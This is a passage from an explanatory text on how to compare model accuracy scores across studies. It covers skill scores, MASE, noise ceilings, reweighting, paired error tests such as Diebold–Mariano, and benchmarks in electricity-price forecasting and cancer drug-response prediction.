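In *Detecting Neuroimaging Biomarkers for Psychiatric Disorders*, Schnack and Kahn (2016) found a similar decline in accuracy with sample size across studies of schizophrenia. Some small studies reached 90% or higher, but the best accuracy was below 70% in studies with more than 150 people per group. Within a single sample, however, accuracy rises as more people are included.

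Schnack and Kahn attribute the decline to differences between patients. A small study can recruit similar patients from one area, but a large one has to accept more varied patients, which may make the illness harder to recognise. If so, the high scores could be genuine but apply only to narrow groups.

Flint and colleagues' experiment shows that the decline doesn't require this explanation. They drew all their small samples from the same pool of people, yet some had very high accuracy and others very low. Chance alone would therefore widen the scatter without raising the average, but selective publication would then raise it by removing many of the low scores. Both explanations could be partly right, and a table of scores can't be used to tell them apart. *Magnetic resonance imaging for individual prediction of treatment response*, a review of depression studies, also found lower accuracy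 in larger samples and could not establish which explanation was correct. Its search of unpublished and informally published work found no sign of publication bias.

Overfitting can add to the pattern of higher scores in smaller studies when a review includes scores from the data used to build the models. *Prediction models for prolonged air leak after pulmonary surgery* found AUCs above 0.90 in only four studies, which had 82 to 539 patients. Two much larger studies, with 6,236 and 30,926 patients, had AUCs of 0.68 and 0.71. The review suggests overfitting as a reason, and many of the models were not tested on outside patients.

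Reviewers often look for missing studies with a funnel plot, which shows each score against its standard error. This can mislead for R² and AUC because the standard error depends on the score. With 100 test cases, an R² of 0.90 has a standard error of 0.02 and an R² of 0.50 has one of 0.07, so high scores look more precise even when all the studies are the same size. This alone can make the plot lopsided. Plotting the scores against the number of independent test cases avoids the problem. If the scores fall as that number grows, the largest studies are usually the best guide to what a method can achieve in a broad population.

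## Rescaling published scores against a common reference

When two studies' outcomes weren't equally hard to predict, a reader can allow for some of the difference by comparing each model's error with that of a simple baseline on the same test cases. The result is a skill score:

skill = 1 − (model's error / baseline's error)

Suppose study A's model has an MAE of 12 and its baseline has 20, while study B's model has 8 and its baseline has 10. The skill is 0.40 in study A and 0.20 in study B. Study B's model has the smaller MAE, but study A's model removes a larger share of its baseline's error.

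That ranking depends on the baseline. Suppose study A used the mean price, and last year's price would have had an MAE of only 14. Against that stronger baseline, study A's skill is 1 − 12/14 = 0.14, which is lower than study B's, although its predictions are the same as before. The general conversion is

new skill = 1 − (1 − old skill) × (old baseline's error / new baseline's error)

Papers often leave out the baseline's error, but readers can sometimes calculate it. If the baseline predicts the test mean for every case, its RMSE equals the standard deviation of the test outcomes. Records of electricity prices and epidemic counts are often public, so a reader can calculate the error of a naive forecast for the same days.

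### One formula under several names

R² is a skill score that uses squared errors, with the mean as the baseline. When that baseline is the mean of the test data, hydrologists call R² the Nash–Sutcliffe efficiency (NSE), so an NSE of 0.80 is the same as an R² of 0.80 calculated this way.

For forecasts of stock returns, Campbell and Thompson (2008), in *Predicting Excess Stock Returns Out of Sample*, use a baseline that changes over time:

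R² = 1 − Σ (rₜ − r̂ₜ)² / Σ (rₜ − r̄ₜ)²

Here rₜ is the return in period t, r̂ₜ is the prediction from a regression fitted to data through period t − 1, and r̄ₜ is the average of all returns through period t − 1. An investor could have calculated both predictions before period t.

Forecasters of prices and sales often use absolute errors instead. The relative MAE is the model's MAE divided by a naive forecast's MAE over the same test period, so a relative MAE of 0.60 is a skill of 0.40. The mean absolute scaled error (MASE) is similar, but it divides by the naive forecast's MAE over the training data.

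| Score | Errors | Baseline | Where the baseline's error comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| R² against the test mean, NSE | Squared | Mean of the test outcomes | Test set |
| Campbell and Thompson's R² | Squared | Average of all earlier outcomes | Test set |
| Relative MAE | Absolute | Naive forecast, such as yesterday's value | Test set |
| MASE | Absolute | Naive forecast | Training set |

Skill based on squared errors looks higher than skill based on absolute errors. If each of a model's errors is 60% as large as the baseline's, its skill is 0.40 with absolute errors and 1 − 0.60² = 0.64 with squared errors. Comparing two studies therefore requires converting their scores to the same kind of error first.

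### Scaling by the error in the training data

Hyndman and Koehler (2006), in *Another look at measures of forecast accuracy*, proposed MASE because other measures break down on quite ordinary data. Two of their examples are the monthly returns on Disney shares and the monthly sales of a lubricant. Both series contain zeros, which make percentage errors infinite or undefined. The documentation of mlr3forecast, a forecasting library, gives the formula as

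MASE = [(1/n) Σ |yᵢ − ŷᵢ|] / [(1/(T − m)) Σ |zₜ − zₜ₋ₘ|]

where z is the training series, T is its length and the lower sum runs from t = m + 1 to T. With m = 1 the naive forecast repeats the previous value. With daily data and m = 7 it repeats the value from the same day last week. The denominator is zero only if the naive forecast was exactly right throughout the training period, which is rare.

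The drawback is that training and test periods can differ in difficulty. According to the documentation of epftoolbox, a library for forecasting electricity prices, price spikes in the training data make MASE smaller, and spikes in the test data make it larger. Suppose a naive forecast has an MAE of 10 in a calm year and 40 in a crisis, and a model has an MAE of 8 in the calm year and 30 in the crisis.

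| Training year | Test year | MASE | Relative MAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crisis | Calm | 8/40 = 0.20 | 8/10 = 0.80 |
| Calm | Crisis | 30/10 = 3.00 | 30/40 = 0.75 |

The model seems 15 times worse in the crisis when judged by MASE, but it was slightly better relative to the naive forecast for the same days. The library's documentation therefore recommends the relative MAE over MASE. Another reason it gives is that two models trained on periods of different lengths have different MASE denominators, even if they forecast the same days.

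A model can have a MASE above 1 without being worse than the naive forecast at the same horizon, because Hyndman and Koehler divided forecast errors at every horizon by the naive forecast's average error one step ahead. For the random walk described earlier, even the best possible forecast four days ahead has a MASE of about 2, so its errors average about twice the one-step naive error.

Some software also changes the definition without changing the name. An R function called `mase()`, according to its help page on Quantargo, calculates the naive error from the test data if the user doesn't supply one from the training data. Two papers that report a "MASE" may therefore have used different denominators.

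### When one baseline is harder to beat

Using the same baseline in both studies isn't enough to make their skill scores comparable. Suppose an outcome varies around a fixed average with variance V, and the correlation between one day's value and the next is φ. Repeating yesterday's value has a mean squared error of 2(1 − φ)V. If the past contains no other useful information, the best forecast moves from the average towards yesterday's value by a fraction φ of the distance, and its mean squared error is (1 − φ²)V. The highest possible skill against yesterday's value is then

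1 − (1 − φ²) / [2(1 − φ)] = (1 − φ) / 2

This is 0.50 when φ = 0, 0.25 when φ = 0.5 and 0.05 when φ = 0.9, so how good a skill of 0.20 is depends on φ. When φ = 0, the outcome is pure noise, and a model with a skill of 0.20 does worse than predicting the average, which has a skill of 0.50. When φ = 0.9, no forecast from past values alone could reach 0.20, so the model must have used other useful information, perhaps a weather forecast.

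A partial remedy is to use whichever simple baseline is more accurate in each study. In this example, that is the average when φ is below 0.5 and yesterday's value when φ is above 0.5.

The mean can be a weak baseline too. Suppose 70% of the variance in a river's flow lies between calendar months, because snow melts every spring. Predicting each month's average flow then gives an NSE of 0.70 without any information about this year's weather. A model with an NSE of 0.85 removes half of the remaining squared error, since 1 − 0.15/0.30 = 0.50. On a river where only 10% of the variance lies between months, a model with an NSE of 0.80 removes 78% of the squared error left after predicting the monthly averages.

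A study's R² can also depend on how many years of history its baseline uses. Campbell and Thompson calculated average returns from 1871 onwards, although many of their predictors became available much later. This gives the average an advantage over the regressions, which they accept because real investors would also have had the longer history. If returns are independent with a constant variance, the average of the past n years has an expected squared error of (1 + 1/n) times that variance. A forecaster who knew only the true long-run average would therefore have an expected R² of about 0.05 against a 20-year average, but about 0.02 against an average of the 56 years of returns available at the start of 1927.

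That difference is as large as many of the effects in this field. After Campbell and Thompson ruled out negative forecasts and coefficients with the wrong sign, seven of their predictors of annual returns had an R² of at least 0.02. An R² of 0.02 would be very poor for house prices, but they calculate that even a very small R² can greatly improve an investor's portfolio, because nobody can predict most of the movement in share prices.

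### Dividing by the noise ceiling

Random measurement error in the test outcomes multiplies R² by the noise ceiling, so dividing by the ceiling reverses the effect:

R² against true values = R² against recorded values / ceiling

Suppose the study with an R² of 0.85 has a ceiling of 0.97, and the study with an R² of 0.70 has a ceiling of 0.80. Dividing each score by its ceiling gives 0.876 and 0.875, so noisier measurement in the second study could account for nearly all of the gap.

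The adjustment relies on the same assumptions as the ceiling, which must come from cases like those in the test set, measured in the same way and averaged over units of the same size. Adjusting RMSE involves subtracting the variance of the measurement error from the squared RMSE, instead of dividing by the ceiling. If the RMSE is 30 and the measurement error has an SD of 18, the RMSE against the true values is √(30² − 18²) = 24.

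Small errors in the ceiling have large effects on the adjusted score. For the study with an R² of 0.70, a ceiling between 0.70 and 0.90 gives an adjusted R² between 0.78 and 1.00. For the GDSC drug tests described earlier, dividing an R² of 0.50 by the published ceiling of 0.81 gives 0.62, while dividing it by the corrected ceiling of 0.62 gives 0.81. It is best to print the unadjusted score and the ceiling beside any adjusted score.

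An adjusted score helps estimate how much of the real pattern a method has found. It can still differ between studies because the true outcomes vary more in one of them, or because one model learned a worse rule from noisy training data.

### Recalculating R² with a common variance

If both papers report an RMSE in the same units, a reader can put the same variance in the denominator for both:

R² on a common scale = 1 − RMSE² / (common SD)²

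In the brain-age example, UK Biobank had an RMSE of 5.169 years and an R² of 0.53, while Cam-CAN, with its much wider age range, had an R² of 0.75. Recalculating UK Biobank's R² with Cam-CAN's age SD of 18.40 years gives 1 − 5.169²/18.40² = 0.92, and recalculating Cam-CAN's R² with UK Biobank's SD gives −0.47.

The UK Biobank model scores better either way, because when the denominator is the same, the study with the lower RMSE always has the higher R². The recalculated R² therefore adds nothing to a comparison of the two RMSEs.

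It also assumes that the UK Biobank model would make errors of the same size across Cam-CAN's age range. But when de Lange and colleagues trained and tested models on narrower age ranges, the errors shrank. The equation used earlier, which lets errors grow with the age range, gives 0.87 instead of 0.92. Even that figure is speculative, because the UK Biobank model was trained on no scans of people under 45.

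De Lange and colleagues suggest that researchers who test predictions in several subgroups use the variance of the group with the widest age range, provided that each subgroup's variance is similar to that of the matching part of the wider sample. Their runs with one model and progressively older test groups allow a rough check of this method. If it worked, using the widest group's SD for every group would give about 0.50 each time.

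| Ages in the test set | R² with the group's own SD | R² with the widest group's SD |
|---|---|---|
| 45–82 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 50–82 | 0.50 | 0.53 |
| 55–82 | 0.30 | 0.53 |
| 60–82 | −0.50 | 0.36 |
| 65–82 | −3.43 | −0.07 |

The recalculation works well for the group aged 55–82, where it raises a misleading score of 0.30 to 0.53. It fails for the oldest group because those predictions were 6.4 years too low on average, and changing the denominator does not correct that error. A common variance is therefore safest when the two groups overlap heavily and the average error is close to zero in both.

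### Benchmark values

Researchers who have the individual cases can calculate the benchmark values that Vergouwe and colleagues proposed for the c-statistic. *Assessing Discriminative Performance at External Validation of Clinical Prediction Models* sets out the steps:

1. Apply the original model to every patient in the new population and calculate the observed c-statistic.
2. Use each patient's predicted risk to draw a made-up outcome. A patient with a predicted risk of 0.30 has the event in 30% of draws. Repeat this at least 100 times and calculate the c-statistic for the made-up outcomes. This is the model-based c-statistic.
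3. Refit the model's coefficients to the real outcomes in the new population and calculate the refitted c-statistic.

A difference between the original and model-based c-statistics reflects a change in case mix, and a difference between the model-based and observed c-statistics reflects errors in the predicted risks.

The same article applies this to a model that predicts death within six months of a brain injury from a patient's age, movement responses and pupil reactions. The model had a c-statistic of 0.71 in the trial used to develop it, and between 0.64 and 0.85 in 14 other studies. Four of those studies show that such scores can arise in very different ways.

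| Study | Observed | Model-based | Refitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| SLIN | 0.68 | 0.69 | 0.68 |
| SKB | 0.68 | 0.75 | 0.72 |
| HIT I | 0.72 | 0.77 | 0.79 |
| APOE | 0.85 | 0.73 | 0.85 |

SLIN and SKB have the same observed c-statistic. The patients in SLIN were more alike, and the model did about as well as it could have with them. The patients in SKB were more varied, so the c-statistic should have risen to 0.75, but it fell because the coefficients didn't suit them. In HIT I the model seems to have kept its accuracy, but only because a more varied group of patients offset the poor coefficients.

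For APOE, the model separated patients far better than its predicted risks implied, yet refitting it didn't improve the separation. This can happen when all the risk factors have stronger effects than in the original trial but keep their relative importance. Multiplying every coefficient by the same amount changes the predicted risks but not the order of the patients, and the c-statistic depends only on the order. Comparing the model's c-statistic with the refitted value therefore can't detect this kind of error, so both benchmarks are needed.

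The article also shows this in a simulation where the model's only predictor had a weaker effect in the new population but more varied values. The observed and refitted c-statistics were both 0.92, the same as in the original population, while the model-based value was 0.96. A significance test based only on the change in the c-statistic found a difference between the populations in 1% to 3% of these simulations.

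The same reasoning gives a benchmark for R². If a model's predictions are right on average for every type of case, and the leftover errors are as large as in the original study, then

expected R² = s_ŷ² / (s_ŷ² + RMSE²)

where s_ŷ is the SD of the predictions in the new population and RMSE comes from the original study. For the two cities with R² values of 0.91 and 0.44, the predictions in the second city have an SD of about 26.4 and the RMSE is 30, so the expected R² is 0.44. Case mix therefore explains the whole drop from 0.91. If the observed R² had been 0.20, the model would also have learned the wrong rule for the second city, or prices there would be noisier. The formula doesn't suit brain age, where the errors change with the spread of ages.

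### Weighting the cases to match another population

A benchmark helps explain a score in the population where it was measured. Researchers can also weight the test cases to estimate the score in a different population, as Brenning and Suesse did for maps.

Suppose a study tests a model on 800 flats, with an MAE of 10, and 200 detached houses, with an MAE of 30. Its overall MAE is 14. In a target city where half the homes are flats and half are detached houses, the expected MAE is 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 30 = 20. With only one characteristic, the weight for each home is the share of its type in the target city divided by the share of that type in the study, which is 0.5/0.8 = 0.625 for each flat and 0.5/0.2 = 2.5 for each detached house.

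With many characteristics, a statistical model has to supply the weights. Morrison, Gatsonis and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Estimation of Loss-Based Measures of Model Performance under Covariate Shift*, describe a version that works for MAE and mean squared error:

1. Combine the study's test cases with a sample from the target population. The target sample needs the inputs but not the outcomes.
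2. Fit a model that estimates the probability p that a case with given characteristics came from the study.
3. Give each test case a weight of (1 − p)/p.
4. Multiply each test case's error by its weight, add up the results and divide by the number of cases in the target sample.

For R², the weights have to go into both sums, because the outcome's variance in the target population may differ too.

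Morrison and colleagues make two assumptions. Cases with the same characteristics must have the same distribution of outcomes in both populations, and every type of case in the target population must have some chance of appearing in the study. The first assumption can't be checked without outcomes from the target population. For example, if an extra square metre adds 3 thousand to the price in the study's city but 2 thousand in the target city, the weighted MAE will be too low.

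The estimate also depends on the model for p, so Morrison and colleagues add another model that predicts the size of the error from a case's characteristics. With enough data, the combined estimate is right if either model is right, a property statisticians call double robustness.

De Jong, Hoogland and colleagues, in *Propensity-based standardization to enhance the validation and interpretation of prediction model discrimination*, use similar weights for a different purpose. They have outcomes from both populations, and they weight the patients in a new study to resemble those used to develop the model. If the weighted c-statistic still differs from the original one, the measured case mix can't be the reason, and the model's coefficients may not suit the new patients. An early version of the method, which Debray, in *Propensity-based standardization methods for prediction model research*,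 describes, calculates

weighted c = Σ wᵢ w_q I(pᵢ > p_q) / Σ wᵢ w_q

The sums cover every pair in which patient i had the condition and patient q didn't. Their predicted risks are pᵢ and p_q, and I is 1 if pᵢ is higher than p_q and 0 otherwise.

Debray's formula for the weights uses the outcome as well as the patient's characteristics, which is risky if the model for the weights is very flexible. Weights that matched the two populations perfectly on both characteristics and outcomes would reproduce the original c-statistic even if the coefficients were no longer right, and so hide the problem the method is meant to find.

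De Jong and colleagues tested eight models for diagnosing deep vein thrombosis, a blood clot usually in the leg, on 12 datasets. The c-statistics differed less between datasets after weighting, so case mix explained part of the variation. In Debray's earlier results, case mix explained most of the variation for a model with only a blood test, but not for models with two or more predictors.

### Overlap between the populations

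In De Jong and colleagues' simulations, weighting gave unbiased results only when the model for the weights allowed for nonlinear relations and the populations overlapped. UK Biobank has nobody under 45, so researchers can't use weighting to estimate how its model would perform across Cam-CAN's full age range. Restricting the Cam-CAN model's score to participants aged 45 to 82 is more promising, because both datasets could then be compared over those ages.

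Thin overlap makes the result imprecise. A common measure of the effective number of cases is (Σw)² / Σw², which is 640 out of 1,000 in the housing example. If the study had included only 20 detached houses, each would have a weight of 25. Together they would carry half of the total weight, and the effective number would fall to 78.

Debray, Vergouwe and colleagues (2015), in *A new framework to enhance the interpretation of external validation studies*, measure how different two samples are. They fit a model that uses the predictors and the outcome to predict which sample each patient came from, and report its c-statistic. A value of 0.5 means that the samples are indistinguishable. They compared the 1,295 patients used to develop a thrombosis model with three new datasets, and the c-statistic was 0.56 for one and 0.71 and 0.68 for the others. A good score in the dataset with 0.56 mainly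 shows that the thrombosis model works on similar patients, and is weaker evidence that it would work elsewhere.

Often a researcher has the cases from one study but only a published table of averages from the other. Liu, Mao and Wang (2025), in *An Estimand-Focused Approach for AUC Estimation, Generalization, and Comparison*, developed a method for this situation that weights the cases as equally as possible while making their weighted averages match the published ones. In the housing example, the published share of detached houses would be enough to calculate the weights of 0.625 and 2.5.

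Their method is for the AUC of a biomarker, such as a blood test or, in their application, how powerfully lung cancer patients climb stairs. They assume that patients with the same characteristics have the same chance of the outcome in both populations, and that patients with the same characteristics and outcome have the same distribution of biomarker values in both. They also assume that the two populations overlap in patient characteristics.

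The method may work or fail depending on which averages a researcher matches. Matching the mean floor area of two cities would still leave one city's homes more varied than the other's, and that difference in spread accounted for the gap between R² values of 0.91 and 0.44. Liu, Mao and Wang note that researchers can also match variances, which requires the other paper to report standard deviations.

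### Choosing a method

None of these methods corrects for leakage, selective reporting or a test set that is too small.

| Method | What it requires | Difference it removes | Differences it leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skill score, relative MAE | The baseline's error on the same test cases | Units, and difficulty that affects the model and baseline equally | How hard the baseline is to beat |
| MASE | The naive forecast's error in the training data | Units | Changes in difficulty between training and test periods, and the forecast horizon |
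| Dividing by the noise ceiling | A reliable estimate of measurement error | Random error in the test outcomes | Spread of the true outcomes, and effects of noisy training data |
| Common variance | Both RMSEs, in the same units, and an SD | The outcome's spread in the denominator of R² | Any effect of that spread on the errors themselves |
| Benchmark values | Individual cases from the new population | The effect of case mix on the explanation of a changed score | The observed scores still describe different populations |
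| Weighting to a target population | Individual cases from the study, and individual data or averages from the target | Differences in the measured characteristics | Unmeasured characteristics, a changed relation between inputs and outcome, and types of case missing from the study |

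## Running competing models on the same data

Rescaling is an indirect way to estimate the score that study B's method would get on study A's data. Someone with study A's data and study B's code can run the method and measure that score.

A fair comparison needs the same data, split, scoring rule and inputs, and similar tuning effort for both methods, which isn't always possible. *Foundation models for electricity price forecasting and battery arbitrage* (Lipiecki and Weron, 2026) compares models designed for electricity prices with pretrained models, which learn from a large collection of other data and then make forecasts without retraining. One pretrained model, Moirai-2, can't use forecasts of demand or of wind and solar power, so it had only past prices. A neural network designed for the task went through four rounds of 500 tuning trials for every test year, while the pretrained models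 had no such tuning. The results are useful for choosing between these models in their current form, but they don't show which design would learn most from the same information.

### Comparing errors case by case

With shared test cases, researchers can subtract one model's error from the other's for each case. Suppose two models forecast electricity prices for five days:

| Day | Model A's absolute error | Model B's absolute error | Difference |
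|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| Tuesday | 6 | 5 | 1 |
| Wednesday | 5 | 3 | 2 |
| Thursday (price spike) | 40 | 38 | 2 |
| Friday (price spike) | 45 | 44 | 1 |
| **Mean** | **20** | **18.6** | **1.4** |

The errors range from 3 to 45, but the two models' errors differ by only 1 or 2 on any given day, and model B is better every day. If one paper had tested A on Monday to Wednesday and another had tested B on Thursday and Friday, their MAEs would have been 5 and 41, and A would have looked far better.

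Pairing the two models' errors by day works because a day that is hard to predict is hard for both models. If the difficulty adds the same amount to both errors, subtracting one error from the other removes it. If it multiplies them instead, some of it remains, but the comparison is still much more precise than one between separate test sets.

The standard error of the mean difference is the SD of the differences divided by √n. With SD_A and SD_B for the SDs of the two models' absolute errors and r for the correlation between them,

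SD of the differences = √(SD_A² + SD_B² − 2r × SD_A × SD_B)

Suppose two models have MAEs of 12 and 11, and each model's absolute errors have an SD of 9. If each model is tested on a separate set of 400 independent cases, the 95% interval for the difference of 1 runs from −0.25 to 2.25. If both are tested on the same 400 cases and their absolute errors have a correlation of 0.9, the interval runs from 0.61 to 1.39. The second interval is about a third as wide, and separate test sets would need ten times as many cases to match it.

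The same method works for R², because both models have the same denominator:

R²(B) − R²(A) = average of (A's squared error − B's squared error) / Var(y)

### The Diebold–Mariano test

Forecasters usually test such differences with the Diebold–Mariano test. Lago, Marcjasz and colleagues (2021), in *Forecasting day-ahead electricity prices*, give the statistic as

DM = √N × (mean difference / SD of the differences)

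where N is the number of differences. If the two sets of forecasts are equally accurate on average, DM approximately follows a standard bell curve in a long test.

In a day-ahead market, an auction sets all 24 hourly prices for the next day at once, so the hourly errors aren't independent. One solution is to add up each model's absolute errors over the day and test the difference between the daily totals. Suppose model A's total is 5 euros higher than model B's on average over 728 days, and the daily differences have an SD of 60 euros. Then DM = √728 × 5/60 = 2.25, and a gap at least this large in B's favour would arise by chance about 1.2% of the time if the forecasts were equally accurate.

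That calculation treats the days as independent. If B tends to stay ahead for weeks at a time, the calculation needs a larger value in place of the SD to allow for the correlation between days. A small p-value also doesn't mean the gap is large, and here it is only 0.21 euros per hour.

The test compares two particular sets of forecasts rather than the methods in general. Lago and colleagues used a related test by Giacomini and White, which accounts for the uncertainty in fitting the models and can check whether recent differences in accuracy predict which model will do better next.

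### A shared benchmark for electricity prices

Lago and colleagues reviewed research on forecasting day-ahead prices and concluded that nobody could tell which methods worked best. Studies used different data, software and error measures. Papers proposing advanced statistical models compared them with simple machine-learning models, papers proposing machine-learning models compared them with simple statistical ones, and both groups found their own kind of model better. Many papers tested their models on only four weeks of prices, one from each season, and some didn't report how they split the data.

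Lago and colleagues therefore published data from five markets, with six years of hourly prices for each, and reserved the last two years for testing. They also released code for two models, LEAR, which selects from 247 inputs, and DNN, which has two hidden layers. They refitted both models every day. For each model, the table shows the MAE after averaging the forecasts from four versions, in euros per megawatt-hour (dollars for PJM, an American market). The relative MAE uses the price from the same hour a week earlier as its naive forecast.

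| Market | Test years | MAE, LEAR | MAE, DNN | Relative MAE, LEAR | Relative MAE, DNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nord Pool (Nordic countries) | 2017–18 | 1.74 | 1.68 | 0.42 | 0.41 |
| PJM (Illinois zone) | 2017–18 | 3.01 | 2.86 | 0.48 | 0.45 |
| Belgium | 2015–16 | 6.14 | 5.87 | 0.60 | 0.58 |
| France | 2015–16 | 3.98 | 3.87 | 0.54 | 0.53 |
| Germany | 2016–17 | 3.96 | 3.41 | 0.43 | 0.37 |

DNN had a lower MAE than LEAR in every market, by 3% to 14%, and the difference was statistically significant everywhere except Nord Pool. But DNN's own MAE was 3.5 times as high in Belgium as in Nord Pool. Comparing LEAR's MAE in Nord Pool with DNN's in Belgium would therefore make LEAR look much better. Dividing each MAE by that of a naive forecast would not correct this, because LEAR's relative MAE in Nord Pool is 0.42 and DNN's in Belgium is 0.58.

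Which model is better also depends on what the user needs. In France, LEAR had a lower RMSE than DNN (10.7 against 11.9), so DNN probably made more very large errors there. Updating the four versions of LEAR took 20 to 25 seconds a day on a laptop, compared with 8 to 20 minutes for DNN.

### How later studies used the benchmark

Two papers' scores may not be comparable even if both use the same standard dataset. *XMatch* (Zhang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) used the same five markets but tested on the last fifth of the data, about 62 weeks instead of 104. Its errors therefore come from a different test period than those in the table.

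Studies can also use the same name for different versions of a standard model. Lago and colleagues' LEAR averages models fitted to the past 8 weeks, 12 weeks, 3 years and 4 years. Lipiecki and Weron replaced the 3- and 4-year periods with 2- and 3-year ones and chose the model's settings differently. El Mahtout and Ziel used a two-year training period and added fuel prices to the inputs.

A rerun can also go wrong. *A Transformer approach for Electricity Price Forecasting* (2024) found that the Transformer, a newer kind of neural network, was significantly more accurate than DNN on four of the five datasets. But in one of the paper's two reruns, DNN had an MAE of 7.17 in PJM, compared with 2.86 in Lago and colleagues' results, and did worse than even the paper's naive forecast, at 4.43. Something important must have differed, perhaps the way the inputs were scaled, so beating this version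 of DNN is weak evidence for the Transformer.

Lago and colleagues also published their models' forecasts, so anyone with a new model can test it on the same days and compare its errors with those of LEAR and DNN without rerunning either one.

Weak competitors remain a problem in newer work on pretrained models. Lipiecki and Weron describe a study of Singapore's market in which such models reduced the percentage error by up to 37.4%, but only compared with general-purpose methods. *Benchmarking Pre-Trained Time Series Models for Electricity Price Forecasting* (Hornek, Sartipi and colleagues, 2025) tested six families of pretrained models on 2024 prices in five European countries. None was significantly more accurate than MSTL, a fairly simple model of daily and weekly cycles. The study didn't include LEAR or DNN, so it doesn't show how the pretrained models compare with the best specialised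 ones.

### Training on one drug study and testing on another

Research on cancer drugs also produced incompatible scores. *Quantitative Structure–Mutation–Activity Relationship Tests (QSMART) model for protein kinase inhibitor response prediction* includes a table of earlier models, with an R² of 0.72 for one, a correlation of 0.6 for another, an AUC of 0.81 for a third and an accuracy of about 0.8 for a fourth. The models were also validated in different ways, so the scores can't be used to rank them.

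Xia and colleagues trained the same models on each of five laboratory datasets and tested them on all five. The models predicted how many cancer cells would survive a given dose of a drug, on a scale from −100 to 100. The table shows the R² of their neural network for the three largest datasets, with MAE in brackets. When the training and test data come from the same dataset, the score is from cross-validation on cell lines held out of training.

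| Trained on | Tested on NCI60 | Tested on CTRP | Tested on GDSC |
|---|---|---|---|
| NCI60 | 0.81 (17.1) | 0.38 (32.2) | 0.24 (35.3) |
| CTRP | 0.44 (29.8) | 0.68 (22.7) | 0.23 (34.4) |
| GDSC | 0.32 (34.0) | 0.25 (36.7) | 0.53 (27.2) |

The scores in each column come from the same test dataset, so comparing them shows which training data worked best for it. In every column, the best training data came from the same laboratory project as the test data. Comparing scores across a row is less informative about the model, because the test datasets differ in difficulty. For example, the model trained on CTRP scored only 0.23 on GDSC, but GDSC measured cell survival with a different chemical test, and even CTRP's own measurements predicted GDSC's poorly.

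The advantage of one method over another also changed between datasets. Replacing a random forest with LightGBM, another method based on decision trees, raised R² from 0.30 to 0.67 within CTRP. When both models were trained on CTRP and tested on a fourth dataset, CCLE, R² rose only from 0.45 to 0.56, and MAE got slightly worse. The neural network was barely better than LightGBM within CTRP, but its R² across datasets was 0.11 higher on average.

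Partin, Vasanthakumari and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking community drug response prediction models*, later ran six models on five datasets, with identical splits for every model. These are the within-dataset R² values for four of the models on the smallest and largest datasets:

| Model | gCSI (4,941 results) | CCLE (9,519) | CTRPv2 (286,665) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LightGBM | 0.782 | 0.801 | 0.784 |
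| UNO | 0.774 | 0.796 | 0.841 |
| GraphDRP | 0.736 | 0.746 | 0.855 |
| tCNNS | 0.591 | 0.705 | 0.639 |

LightGBM ranked first on the two small datasets but fifth of the six models on CTRPv2, where the neural networks had far more data to learn from. Accuracy fell sharply when the models were tested on datasets they weren't trained on. HiDRA, for example, had an R² of 0.72 within a version of GDSC but averaged only 9% of that on the other four datasets.

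Partin and colleagues didn't tune the models exhaustively and therefore reported no significance tests. Some of them had also helped develop UNO, which had the highest average R² within datasets, and may have known better how to set it up than the other models.

### Competitions

In a competition, the organisers give many teams the same training data, keep the test outcomes hidden and score all the predictions in the same way. Each team has a reason to tune its own method well, so methods are less likely to be compared with poorly tuned alternatives.

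In the Fragile Families Challenge, 160 teams tried to predict six life outcomes using data from a study that follows children from birth. According to Tipton, even the best predictions were inaccurate and only slightly better than a simple benchmark. A single team's poor result could have come from a poor choice of method, but that is much less likely when 160 teams get similar results.

The competition doesn't show why the outcomes were so hard to predict. The survey may have missed important facts about the families, there may have been too few of them to learn from, or the outcomes may depend largely on later events. More teams working on the same data couldn't distinguish between these explanations.

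### Do rankings carry over to new data?

Users of a benchmark usually want to know whether the model that did best on its data will also do best on theirs. Lipiecki and Weron's study gives some evidence, because it tested nine pretrained models and two specialised ones in three countries from 2021 to 2025. The table shows the MAE of seven of the eleven, with their rank among all eleven in brackets. TabPFN and Mitra were pretrained on artificial data tables, Chronos-2 and Moirai-2 were pretrained on time series, and DDNN is a neural network designed for electricity prices.

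| Model | Germany | Poland | Spain |
|---|---|---|---|
| TabPFN-3 | 12.59 (1) | 13.25 (1) | 11.18 (2) |
| TabPFN-2 | 12.62 (2) | 13.47 (3) | 11.01 (1) |
| DDNN | 14.58 (4) | 14.97 (8) | 12.66 (5) |
| Mitra | 15.69 (5) | 14.78 (6) | 12.64 (4) |
| LEAR | 15.93 (7) | 14.86 (7) | 13.33 (8) |
| Chronos-2 | 16.13 (8) | 14.76 (5) | 12.94 (6) |
| Moirai-2 | 21.84 (11) | 18.21 (11) | 15.33 (11) |

Three versions of TabPFN took the top three places in every country, and another three models took the bottom three in every country. The rank correlations between countries, calculated from all eleven MAEs, are 0.85 to 0.95. The middle ranks were less stable. DDNN ranked fourth in Germany but eighth in Poland, where the MAEs of the models in fourth to ninth place were within half a euro of each other.

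The drug models' rankings were less consistent. Between CCLE and CTRPv2, the rank correlation for Partin and colleagues' six models is only 0.03, although tCNNS came last on both and UNO second on both. The datasets for the three electricity markets cover the same years and are the same size, while the two drug datasets differ thirtyfold in size. Rankings may therefore carry over better between similar datasets, but two examples are too few to establish this.

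Neural networks haven't consistently beaten LEAR either. DNN beat LEAR in all five of Lago and colleagues' markets, but LEAR had a slightly lower MAE than DDNN in Poland. *Analyzing Uncertainty Quantification in Statistical and Deep Learning Models* (2025) scored forecasts of the whole range of likely prices, and three versions of LEAR did significantly better than all the other models. These studies used different versions of the models as well as different data, so the reversals can't all be attributed to differences between the markets.

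A more accurate model may not be more useful. Lipiecki and Weron simulated a trader who uses the forecasts to buy electricity, store it in a battery and sell it later. In Germany, with the most cautious bids, the trader earned 86,123 euros over five years using DDNN and 80,768 using TabPFN-3, even though DDNN's MAE was 16% higher.

### Old, overused and leaked benchmarks

Benchmarks also go out of date. Lago and colleagues' data end in 2018, before the energy crisis, so a model that does well on them has not been tested on prices like those of 2022. The lowest German MAE in their main comparison was 3.41, while the lowest in Lipiecki and Weron's study was 12.59.

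When many researchers use the same test set, the best score is partly luck, just as it is when one team reports only the best of its many results. If researchers then adopt the winning model's design and try small changes to it, they may keep fitting the peculiarities of that test set.

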